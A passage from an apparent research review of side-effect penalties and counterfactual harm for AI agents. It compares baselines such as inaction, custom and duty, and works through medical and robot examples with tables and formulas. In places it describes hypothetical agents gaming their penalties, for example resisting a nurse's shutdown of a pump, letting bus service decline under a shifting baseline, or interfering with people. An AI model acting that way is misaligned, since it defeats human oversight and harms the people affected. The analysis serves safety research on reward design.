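Such a baseline also creates a new problem with shutdown. If the baseline is a working pump, the agent loses 7 points by letting a nurse disconnect the pump, so it has a reason to resist her. The designer can avoid this by writing $\pi_0$ so that it lets the nurse disconnect the pump, but would have to do the same for every other legitimate way of stopping it.

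### What designers have built

Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as a baseline, but both inaction baselines they tested use the no-op. Tong and colleagues still used a no-op in 2025. Turner made the suggestion in a comment, without an experiment.

Researchers working on decision support have come closer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns systems that help an expert by narrowing the possible answers. The baseline is the answer the same expert would have given alone. A system can therefore do harm only when the expert would have been right without it. The designer chooses a limit, $\alpha$, and the method looks for settings that keep the expected harm below it.

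Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 80 scans out of 100 correctly. With the system she reads 90 correctly, but gets 3 wrong that she would have got right alone. The harm is 3%, even though her accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, so a limit of 2% would rule the system out. The limit is a cap on harm, not a penalty that the designer subtracts from a reward. The comparison uses a normal-course baseline wherever experts ordinarily decide alone.

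*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* can use a hospital's usual treatment as the reference action, but this covers only the patient's outcome, not side effects on the rest of the hospital.

### Harming while doing one's duty

Immerman rejects the moral-minimum account because of a case called Dog Attack. A parent is walking with a toddler when an angry dog runs at the child. The parent can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog's shoulder. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so the dog is no worse off than if the parent had done the moral minimum. The account therefore implies that the parent didn't harm the dog, which is plainly false.

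The account can also make the opposite mistake and count help as harm. If you promise your spouse to do something nice for your in-laws and do a little less than you promised, you have still helped them, but the account classifies this as harm. Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent, and supports this with the way people answer accusations. A police officer who says "I didn't do anything to him" is denying that he did harm, while one who says he was only doing what he was supposed to do is making an excuse for it.

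A wrong verdict about the dog doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. A robot guarding the child would throw the rock without penalty, as it should if nothing else would work. But the choice can go wrong when a gentler option exists. Suppose that shouting would also scare the dog off but would reduce the robot's reward by 0.5 points, perhaps because it delays another job. The dog's welfare is 10 if the robot leaves it alone or shouts, and 7 if the rock hits it. The designer's policy for this emergency is to throw a rock.

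| Baseline for the dog | Throw the rock | Shout | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing (10) | −3 | −0.5 | Shout |
| The robot does its duty as written (7) | 0 | −0.5 | Throw the rock |

We would expect an agent with a duty baseline to do as much damage as its duties allow whenever that saves it effort. The in-laws example also suggests that an agent that can choose its own commitments would learn to make few of them. Suppose the in-laws' welfare is 5 if the robot does nothing, 9 if it keeps its promise and 8 if it falls slightly short. A robot that promised and fell short would incur a penalty of 1, even though it left them 3 points better off than if it had done nothing, while a robot that promised nothing and did nothing would incur no penalty.

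### Defining harm by duty and duty by harm

A designer could handle Dog Attack by rewriting the duty, so that the robot must protect the child by the least harmful means. But this is circular, because the robot would have to know what counts as harm to work out its duty, and this baseline defines harm by that same duty. Immerman raises the same difficulty for attempts to explain moral obligation partly by a duty to do no harm. He doesn't think it necessarily defeats an account of harm, because the account can have other uses.

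Circularity is a more serious problem for a penalty, because a circular definition may fail to pick out any baseline. In the earlier example of the removal robot in Ana's hall, dragging the box leaves her welfare at 3, taking the detour leaves it at 6, and clearing the hall leaves it at 10. Suppose the robot's only duty is not to harm Ana, and an action harms her if it leaves her worse off than the least generous action that meets this duty would.

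| Proposed baseline | Actions that harm Ana | Actions that meet the duty | Lowest welfare among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | Drag, detour, clear | 3 |
| 6 | Drag | Detour, clear | 6 |
| 10 | Drag, detour | Clear | 10 |

In each row, the last figure equals the starting baseline, so all three baselines satisfy the definition. But with the truncated penalty, the robot drags the box if the baseline is 3 and clears the hall if it is 6 or 10.

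The designer can avoid the circularity by listing duties that don't mention harm, such as carrying boxes through the garden. Tahzib argues that harm then explains almost nothing, because if a moral theory has already settled what each person is due, calling an action harmful only repeats the theory's conclusion. Joel Feinberg similarly said that legislators need further criteria to apply the harm principle, which is otherwise a "mere empty receptacle". Tahzib points out that, on Raz's definition, a defender of the Inquisition could say that the state owes its citizens protection from heresy and harms them by failing to provide it. Tahzib therefore thinks that the definition needs some limit on which moral theories people can use with it, such as a minimum of plausibility.

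Redundancy matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher, since a penalty can usefully enforce rules that somebody has already chosen. But the designer could simply run $\pi_0$, the policy that follows those rules. The reason not to must be that the agent can do the task much better than $\pi_0$ can, as Turner had in mind.

### The allergic patient

Beckers and colleagues use a medical case to object to default actions as a baseline. A doctor prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. The most obvious default action is to follow the clinical guidelines. The doctor did that, so measuring harm against this default means comparing the prescription with itself, which gives a harm of zero.

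The same thing happens with any penalty that uses a guideline as its baseline. Following the guideline is never penalized, whatever the state of the world, just as standing still is never penalized with a no-op baseline. This matters most when the agent could have known that following the guideline would do harm. Suppose that a prescribing agent can see a patient's allergy in her record, but the guideline recommends the standard drug without mentioning allergies. The patient's health would be 6 without treatment, 2 after the standard drug and 8 after an alternative. The standard drug earns the agent 1 point and the alternative earns 0.5, because it takes longer to arrange. With $\beta=1$ and a truncated penalty, the scores are as follows.

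| Baseline | Standard drug | Alternative | No treatment | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline (2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Standard drug |
| No treatment (6) | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | Alternative |

The agent with the guideline baseline knowingly gives her the drug that makes her ill. Penalizing the absolute difference would be even worse, because the alternative would then incur a penalty of 6 for leaving her healthier than the guideline would.

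Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. In their version of the case, a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. They say the natural question is how harmful the drug itself was, so the default should be no treatment. In another example, the guidelines require a treatment, the doctor gives none, and the patient dies. Here the default is the required treatment. If it would cure 60% of the patients who die without it, and a death counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.6. A bystander with no duty of care who also gives no treatment does zero harm, because the default for the bystander is no treatment.

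These answers all seem right, and they are useful at an inquest, where somebody can decide which question to ask after the death. They are less useful to a designer, who has to choose the default before the agent meets any patients. A rule for switching defaults would have to recognise when the guideline itself was dangerous, which the agent with the guideline baseline fails to do.

### A default for the agent or for the victim

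Beckers and colleagues avoid the allergy problem by using a default utility instead of a default action. The patient's default might be her health before the prescription, whatever the guideline says. They give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they see the room for disagreement as an advantage. For example, a dispute over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life can be described as a dispute over her default.

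The choice of default can decide whether an act counts as harm, even when everyone agrees on the facts. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks her arm. Veronica hasn't harmed Betty if the default is drowning, but she has if the default is being rescued unhurt and Veronica could have managed that. A rescue robot with the lower default could break arms without penalty, while one with the higher default would have a reason to be careful. Both could also be rewarded for the rescue, so the higher default need not discourage rescue attempts.

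A default utility is set for the victim, however, so it can't easily vary with the person who acts. Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, and keeps them. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob, and does so, but wouldn't have dared if he had been holding a club. To count the robbery as a harm, Bob's default has to be higher than his utility after being robbed. But then Alice has harmed him too, because he is below his default and would have been better off if she had given him her clubs. With default actions, the modeller can set "doesn't rob Bob" for Eve and "keeps her clubs" for Alice, which makes only Eve's action harmful.

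For a designer with one agent, this favours default actions over default levels of welfare. If a robot incurred a penalty whenever someone it could have helped fell below a default level of welfare, it would be penalised for every robbery it could have prevented.

### When the custom is harmful

The normal course of events is a poor baseline when harm is routine. In Nozick's example, an enslaved man is beaten every day, so another beating leaves him no worse off than usual. Similarly, an agent whose baseline is a harmful custom can continue the custom without penalty.

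Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward grows with production, and it is penalized for releasing more waste than an idle plant would. Other baselines could replace the idle plant. Suppose that such plants normally release 8 tonnes of toxic waste, that a filter would cut this to 3 tonnes, and that the people living nearby are entitled to a limit of 2 tonnes. The reward is 10 points for running as usual and 9 for running with the filter, and the penalty is 1 point per tonne above the baseline.

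| Baseline | Run as usual | Run with the filter | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle plant (0 tonnes) | 2 | 6 | Filter |
| Normal practice (8 tonnes) | 10 | 9 | As usual |
| What the neighbours are due (2 tonnes) | 4 | 8 | Filter |

With normal practice as the baseline, the system pollutes as much as its competitors do and has no reason to install the filter. If the penalty used the absolute difference from that baseline, installing the filter would score only 4, because the system would incur a penalty for polluting less than normal. The entitlement baseline corrects the customary level of pollution, but only because somebody has supplied the limit of 2 tonnes.

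Customs also change, sometimes because of the agent. *Coercion* reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that Nozick's baseline is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making a poorer offer, not a threat. After a few months, the higher price is normal.

An agent could exploit this if its designer kept updating the baseline from recent records. For example, an AI system running a bus service might lower the quality from 10 to 4 over a year, by half a point each month. The monthly penalties add up to 39 if the baseline stays at 10, but only 6 if the baseline is always the previous month's quality. In the second case, the system can also keep the service at 4 indefinitely without further penalty, so it has little reason to stop the decline if each cut saves money. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but eventually reflects outdated practice.

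### Who supplies the norm

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner asked how a designer would know what should happen. Side-effect penalties were supposed to spare designers from spelling that out. A baseline of proper conduct for a household robot would have to cover doors, pets, neighbours and everything else the robot might affect, which is nearly the same list the designer couldn't write in the first place.

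A norm baseline is easier to specify where people have already written rules for a narrow job. Drivers have a highway code and hospitals have treatment guidelines, and in both settings doing nothing is often dangerous. A norm baseline is therefore more useful for a car or a hospital pump than for a cleaning robot.

Even when rules are written down, people can dispute which norm applies. Beckers and colleagues describe an AI system that examines brain scans and recommends surgery when it finds a tumour. It is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies. His family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best available policy, so the family should compare his death only with outcomes possible under that policy. A penalty based on the family's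 baseline would count the death against the system, but one based on the hospital's baseline would not, and it would give the system no incentive to learn from the doctors who could have seen the tumour.

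## Can a penalty detect harm when outcomes are uncertain?

Like the brain-scan system, a treatment can improve average results and still harm some patients. Richens and colleagues show this with a choice between two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

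With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. In the model, each patient's outcome depends on three independent traits: robustness enough to recover untreated (50% of patients), resistance to treatment 1 (40%) and allergy to treatment 2 (20%). The results for 100 patients are as follows.

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
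| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

### Three ways to compare with doing nothing

Suppose a designer wants a penalty that reflects the doctors' preference. The no-op is to give no treatment, survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the penalty is the truncated difference. The designer could compare average outcomes with and without treatment, the outcomes of a random treated patient and a random untreated one, or each patient's own outcomes with and without treatment.

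| Comparison | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent samples | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| The same patient in both cases | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Average survival rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with either treatment, so the first comparison shows no loss. With independent samples, there is a loss whenever the treated patient dies and the untreated one lives, which has probability $0.2\times0.5=0.1$ for both treatments, so only the third comparison distinguishes the treatments.

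With independent samples, doing nothing also gets a strangely high penalty of 0.25, more than either treatment gets, because two untreated patients often have different outcomes.

Attainable utility compares averages, because each of its $Q$ values is an expected total of future reward. If one auxiliary goal is to keep the patient alive, its value is 0.5 for the no-op and 0.8 for either treatment. The absolute difference is 0.3 for both treatments, so the penalty can't distinguish between them. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, which measures shifts in probabilities, has the same limitation, since both treatments raise the chance of survival from 50% to 80%.

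Relative reachability compares two particular states, so its result depends on how the designer samples the baseline state. A separate run of the simulator gives independent samples, while a rerun with the same random numbers gives the third comparison. In a deterministic world, all three comparisons agree, so an experiment there can't show which one a penalty makes.

The difference also matters for interference. In the earlier example, a person may walk into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. If the vase is worth 1, these are the expected penalties:

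| What the agent does | Averages | Independent samples | Same occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Keeps the person out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the person out and breaks the vase one time in ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With independent samples, the agent has a reason to lock the door, because it incurs a penalty for accidents it didn't cause. Only the last column gives the right incentives in all three rows.

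### The harm formula

Richens and colleagues define harm by the third comparison. Let $a$ be the action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility. Let $\bar a$ be the default action, which here is no treatment, and $Y_{\bar a}$ the outcome it would have led to. The counterfactual harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

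To apply the formula, we first infer what we can about the patient from her outcome. If she died after treatment 2, she must have been allergic, but we can't tell from her death whether she was robust. She would have had a 50% chance of living untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.1. If she died after treatment 1, she can't have been robust, so she would have died untreated and the harm is 0.

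The benefit $b$ is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a,x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x].$$

For any pair of outcomes, either the benefit or the harm is zero, and the benefit minus the harm equals the change in utility. Averaging over all pairs proves the theorem. Both treatments raise expected utility by 0.3, but treatment 1 does so with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

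To make the agent averse to harm, they replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility,

$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ is the degree of harm aversion. With $\lambda=1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In general, the agent accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least $1+\lambda$ units of benefit. This has the same form as a truncated side-effect penalty, except that the penalty and the reward measure the same person's utility.

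Holding each patient's traits fixed doesn't separate the treatments under every comparison a designer might choose. *Quantifying Harm* measures harm as the largest loss relative to any available alternative. Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 then does some harm, because some patients who die after it would have lived with treatment 2. In their model, these are 16% of patients. But another 16% die after treatment 2 and would have lived with treatment 1 or no treatment, so the treatments tie again under a simple average.

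### Why an extra charge for bad outcomes isn't enough

Penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than one after treatment 1 avoids counterfactuals and works for the patients described above, but it can fail for other patients with the same survival rates. Suppose that in another hospital both treatments still save 80%, but everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have lived untreated, and everyone who dies after treatment 2 would have died anyway. The agent still chooses treatment 1 because the survival rates haven't changed, even though treatment 1 now has a harm of 0.2 and treatment 2 has a harm of 0.

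Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it scores only the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem assumes that the person's preferences depend on outcomes, not only on the agent's action. It shows that such a change exists, but not that an agent is likely to encounter it. The same reasoning applies to any side-effect penalty calculated from averages or probabilities, since those are identical in the two hospitals.

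Their investment example shows what can happen when an agent avoids risk instead of harm. Alice invests \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the \$80, or make a clever trade that adds \$10 for certain. An assistant penalised for the variance of her return never makes the trade, whatever the penalty weight. It rescales the investment or, when the weight is high enough, cancels it. This penalty counts the market's ups and downs as if the assistant had caused them, so the assistant interferes with Alice's investment to reduce them. An assistant penalised for harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

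### The dose experiment

Richens and colleagues also applied the harm-penalised utility to aripiprazole, a drug for psychotic disorders. They used a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, to predict how much a patient's symptom score improves at each daily dose. The response varies between patients. The default action is a dose of zero.

The dose with the best average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda=100$, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the 19.3 mg peak, small reductions in dose cut the harm steeply.

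| Reduction in average improvement | Reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 90% |

These are large proportional cuts in a very small expected harm. At 19.3 mg, the published parameters give an average improvement of about 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, which is why even a weight of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg.

The calculation also assumes that the random noise in a patient's score would be the same with the drug as without it, so the noise cancels out. If the noise differed, more patients would count as harmed, and we couldn't tell from the trials which assumption was right.

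### What trials can't measure

A trial can show how many patients live with a treatment and how many live without it. It can't treat and not treat the same patient, so it never shows how the two outcomes go together. When the outcome is simply life or death, classical probability bounds limit the harm to the range

$$\max\{0,\,P(Y_{\bar a}=1)-P(Y_a=1)\}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[h]\;\le\;\min\{P(Y_{\bar a}=1),\,P(Y_a=0)\}.$$

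This puts the harm of each treatment between 0 and 0.2. The true values, 0 and 0.1, lie in this range, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow it.

When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper bound on harm, which guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm than its weight allows. Under this penalty, each treatment scores $0.8-0.2\lambda$, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. If $\lambda$ is above 1.5, the agent treats nobody, even though treatment 1 would save 30 patients in every 100 and harm none.

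Better measurements can help. Suppose a blood test showed which patients were robust, meaning they would live untreated, and all the others would die untreated. A death after treatment would then be a harm if the patient was robust and not otherwise. A trial that used the test would therefore measure the harm exactly, though few real tests predict a patient's future so well.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* fills the gap with an assumption. Its penalty is $\beta$ times the harm rate, the share of people in the same state who would do worse with action $a$ than with the reference action $a'$. To calculate it, the designer assumes a correlation $\rho$ between each person's two possible outcomes. In the standard version of the method,

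$$\text{harm rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a')-r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the average outcome of an action, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a treatment raises the average by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24% if $\rho$ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and about 1% if it is 0.9. No amount of data on actual outcomes can determine $\rho$, so the paper recommends trying a range of values.

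The experimenters tested the method on 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four drug combinations. With $\rho=0.5$, they estimated the following results.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Learned with $\beta=3$ | 5.32 | 0.126 |
| Learned with $\beta=7$ | 4.90 | 0.065 |

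The heavier penalty cut the harm rate by about three quarters and the outcome by 19%. Both learned policies with a penalty did much better than historical treatment on both measures. Nobody can observe the harm rate directly, so the accuracy of these figures depends on the assumed correlation. The estimated harm rate for the policy without a penalty is 0.268 at all three values of $\rho$ tested, although the formula makes it depend on $\rho$. The experimenters may have scored every policy with a single value of $\rho$. If so, the test shows that the method learns similar policies under different assumptions, but not that the policies are equally safe under all of them.

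The harm rate also covers only the outcome of the current step. A drug that hurts the patient two months later adds nothing to the harm rate when she takes it. Richens and colleagues sketch a similar rule for training agents over many steps, which compares the immediate reward with the reward the default action would have given from the same state. Both use stepwise baselines without an inaction rollout, so neither would penalize dropping the vase from a tall building.

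### Inferring harm from conduct

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that an auditor who watches an agent's behaviour can only put bounds on the harm the agent believes its decisions cause. The paper assumes that the agent acts on an internal model of the world and correctly predicts how often each decision succeeds. The auditor sees the same success rates but not the model.

For example, an agent that knows all the survival rates for the two treatments could believe that treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived, or that it kills 20 such people in every 100. Both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. If it maximises survival, it is indifferent between the treatments under either belief, so we can't learn anything about harm from its choice.

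The bounds are sometimes useful. If a decision fails in only 1% of cases, an agent with accurate predictions can't believe that it harms more than 1% of people. The corresponding result for fairness, which asks whether a person would have fared differently as a member of another group, is much weaker, because the agent's behaviour is always consistent with zero unfairness and with a wide range of other values.

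### Harm that runs in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that even with perfect knowledge of each patient's fate, "less harmful than" can form a cycle: A is less harmful than B, B is less harmful than C, and C is less harmful than A. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from worst to best: death (1), tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2), tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3), latent tuberculosis (4), cure with side effects (5) and cure without side effects (6).

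Without treatment, one sixth of the patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics cure half of them, with side effects, and leave the other half with the more resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with the less resistant disease. Six patients could fit these figures as follows. (The table corrects one outcome in the version that Sawant and Stensrud print, which doesn't match their totals.)

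| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four of the six patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and four do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But four also do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped more patients than it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

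The circle doesn't depend on this particular group. The trial figures alone imply that strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3, and no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6.

Sawant and Stensrud explain that the circle arises because this measure counts how many patients are worse off, not how much worse off they are. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. If each step up the scale is worth 1 point, every switch between two of the three options does the same expected harm, 4/6 of a point per patient, and an equal amount of good, so the circle disappears.

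The hospital can't return to its starting option under the harm-penalised utility, even if it resets the default after every switch. By the benefit-harm theorem, it switches only if expected utility rises by more than $\lambda$ times the harm, and expected utility can't rise at every step of a cycle. The same is true of *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which counts harmed people but measures outcomes by size. The objection therefore applies to rules that measure both benefits and harms by the number of people affected. A milder version remains for any harm rate, because the least harmful alternative depends on the default. With no treatment as the default, strong antibiotics harm two of the six patients and weak ones harm four. With strong antibiotics as the default, weak antibiotics harm two and no treatment harms four.

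Sawant and Stensrud prefer "interventionist harm", which counts a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the current standard treatment. A trial can measure this directly, and the resulting ranking of treatments is never circular, but the ranking depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

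Interventionist harm again compares averages, so it can't distinguish the two treatments that Richens and colleagues began with. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wants to protect. A patient who cares only about surviving, and doesn't know whether she is allergic, has no reason to prefer treatment 1. An agent with $\lambda=1$ would prefer treatment 1 even if it saved only 75% of patients, because treatment 2 scores 0.7. In every 100 patients, five more would then die than under treatment 2, so that the agent could avoid killing ten who would have survived without treatment.

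That is hard to defend when the agent chooses for one patient who bears both the risk and the benefit. It is easier to defend for side effects, where the losses and gains often fall on different people. If a delivery robot breaks one neighbour's vase and happens to save another's, the average number of vases hasn't changed, but the first neighbour still has a complaint.

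## Does any baseline escape both families of problems?

None of the main baselines passes every test, and those that pass most of them need information that designers hoped to do without. The philosophers' tests are counterexamples in which an account of harm gives the wrong verdict about changes with outside causes, preemption, omission, or harm that someone has a duty to cause. The engineers' tests are cases where a penalty gives the agent an incentive to interfere, to offset what it has achieved, to ignore delayed effects, or to do nothing when inaction is dangerous.

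| Test | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollout | Normal conduct | Required conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside change | Fails: blames the treatment for the disease | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Preemption | Fails: counts the push that saves you from the car as harm | Fails: the doomed vase breaks in the baseline too | Fails: smashing a doomed vase costs little | Fails: a competent robot would also let the doomed vase fall | Fails: if Alice does her duty, Eve still robs Bob |
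| Omission | Fails: blames a bystander for a stranger's illness | Fails: never counts a missing tip | Fails: never counts a missing tip | Passes if the policy follows the custom | Passes if someone lists the duties |
| Obligatory harm | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails: any parent would throw the rock at the dog | Fails: the parent had to throw the rock |
| Interference | Fails: takes the sushi off the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
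| Offsetting | Fails with absolute differences: smashes its own gift | Fails: puts the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Delayed effects | Passes | Passes | Fails: runs the red light | Passes if the policy brakes | Passes if the duties include braking |
| Unsafe inaction | Passes | Fails: a car that took over at speed may crash | Fails: the pump may stop | Passes | Passes |
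| What the designer supplies | A record of one state | A no-op, a forecast and a clock | A no-op and a forecast | A competent policy | A list of duties |

The passes in the last two columns come from working through examples, because such baselines were suggested without being tested. These passes also depend on the policy or the list of duties being good.

Every baseline fails on preemption. Those in the last four columns fail for the same reason they pass on interference. A forecast that includes the diner eating the sushi also includes the vase falling off the shelf. Blocking a causal path restores the full penalty for the vase, but it also makes Alice's merciful shot count as a harm.

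### Two lists of requirements

Immerman and Krakovna each set out what a good baseline should do. Immerman thinks it should hold external factors constant, replace the act with something neutral, and keep harm independent of obligation. Krakovna wants a baseline that penalises delayed effects, creates no incentive to interfere, and has the Markov property, meaning the designer can compute it from the previous state alone. Krakovna also wants to stop the agent from undoing its own task, but leaves that to the task reward.

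The two lists are most similar in how they treat changes the agent didn't cause. Immerman's first lesson and Vika's rule against interference both exclude such changes from the comparison.

They also both keep morality out of the baseline, but for different reasons. Immerman thinks a moral baseline gives false verdicts, as in Dog Attack, while Vika thinks it takes too much human input. A way to collect moral information with little human input would therefore answer Vika's worry but not Immerman's.

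The lists conflict over neutrality, because the baseline in a moving car can't be both neutral and safe. On Immerman's minimal definition, you act neutrally towards people when you neither help nor harm them. If the baseline included help, you could leave somebody worse off than the baseline by helping less. Steering a taxi along the road helps the passenger, so if the baseline is a policy that does this, a taxi that brings the passenger home safely but five minutes late counts as harming them. If the baseline is a no-op, letting the taxi crash counts as harming nobody.

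The Markov property has no counterpart in Immerman's list, and it fits badly with many judgements about harm because those judgements depend on history. If the golf-shop clerk keeps the clubs, this harms Bob because he paid for them last week. A designer can restore the Markov property by including the payment in the current state, but has to know in advance that payments matter.

Both authors end up comparing the agent with one that does nothing for a while. Their agreement is weaker support for this baseline than it seems, because neither list of requirements covers outside threats or dangerous inaction, where doing nothing is a poor comparison.

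A do-nothing baseline doesn't always satisfy Immerman's own first lesson either. In a case from Johansson and Risberg, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him anyway if he hadn't sung. The song didn't cause the kick, so by Immerman's test the kick is external to the song and should stay in the comparison case. But if Alexander had done nothing to Brian, he wouldn't have kicked him, so the worse-than-nothing account implies that the song harmed Brian.

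Johansson and Risberg consider limiting the account to the total effect of everything Alexander does to Brian. They find this disappointing because the debate is about which events harm people. But a penalty for one step needs only the total effect, because a no-op replaces everything the robot does in that step.

Judging each part of an action by itself would create a new problem. In another of their cases, two injected chemicals cause great pleasure together, but either one alone would cause great pain. If we evaluate each injection as though it happened alone, we must say that each one harms the patient. Similarly, a designer who tested each arm of a robot separately might conclude that each arm endangers a vase that the two can lift safely together.

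### Same structure, different verdicts

A more general argument applies to any baseline computed only from how the world works. Its examples come from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* and from Richens and colleagues, but the extension to side-effect penalties is this reference's own.

Batman keeps his golf clubs, and an American diner keeps the money he might have left as a tip. Let $G$ be 1 if the man gives and 0 if he doesn't. The outcome is $O=G$, and the other person's utility is also 1 or 0. Neither man gives anything, so the actual utility is 0 in both cases. If a baseline sets the comparison utility at $b$, the measured loss is

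$$\max(b-0,\,0)=b.$$

For Batman not to count as harming Robin, $b$ must be 0, but for the diner to count as harming the waiter, $b$ must be greater than 0. A rule that uses only the equations and the utilities has to give the same $b$ in both cases, so it can't produce both verdicts.

The argument has three premises:

1. The two cases have the same causal structure and the same utilities.
2. The right verdicts on them differ.
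3. A baseline computed only from causal structure and utilities gives them the same verdict.

Such a baseline must therefore misjudge at least one of the two cases. The same problem arises with the stolen dollar and the merciful shot. Bob's actual utility is 1 in both, so the comparison utility must be above 1 for the theft to count as harm, but 1 or less for the shot not to count as harm.

Adding the starting state doesn't help, because Robin and the waiter both begin with nothing. Penalising only what the agent caused isn't enough either, because judgements about causation come in similar pairs. Beckers and colleagues describe an officer who can order two soldiers to shoot somebody. One soldier obeys orders, and the other is an enemy spy who does the opposite, so the victim dies either way. Saying that the officer caused the death sounds right if the officer gives the order, but much less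 plausible if the officer doesn't. Beckers and colleagues note that researchers commonly deal with such pairs by adding norms to the theory of causation.

### Adding facts, doubting verdicts or learning from people

The first premise looks weaker if we add more to the model. Suppose we treat the diner's whole visit as the act and compare it with a world where he never came in. If another customer would have taken the table and left a tip, the waiter has lost a tip. But Robin would have had no clubs even if Batman had never thought of giving him any. We can therefore distinguish the two cases without appealing to custom.

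It doesn't work on a quiet night, when the table would have stayed empty and the waiter has lost only the effort of serving. A waiter in a European city where nobody tips has lost the same effort, but only the American waiter has a complaint.

The theft and the shooting differ in Alice's purpose, and a designer with a simulator could test for purpose by changing Eve's plans. If Eve had meant to let Bob go, a merciful Alice would not have fired, whereas a thief would probably have taken the dollar even if Eve had meant to leave Bob alone. The designer would have to repeat the test as training changed the agent's behaviour.

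Another way to add information is to change the utilities, perhaps by counting a missed tip as worse than a missed gift. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in a paper also called *Harm*, argues that the usual counterfactual account only seems neutral between theories of well-being. But changing the utilities doesn't help a no-op baseline, because the waiter gets no tip in the comparison case either, so the loss is zero however bad it is to miss a tip.

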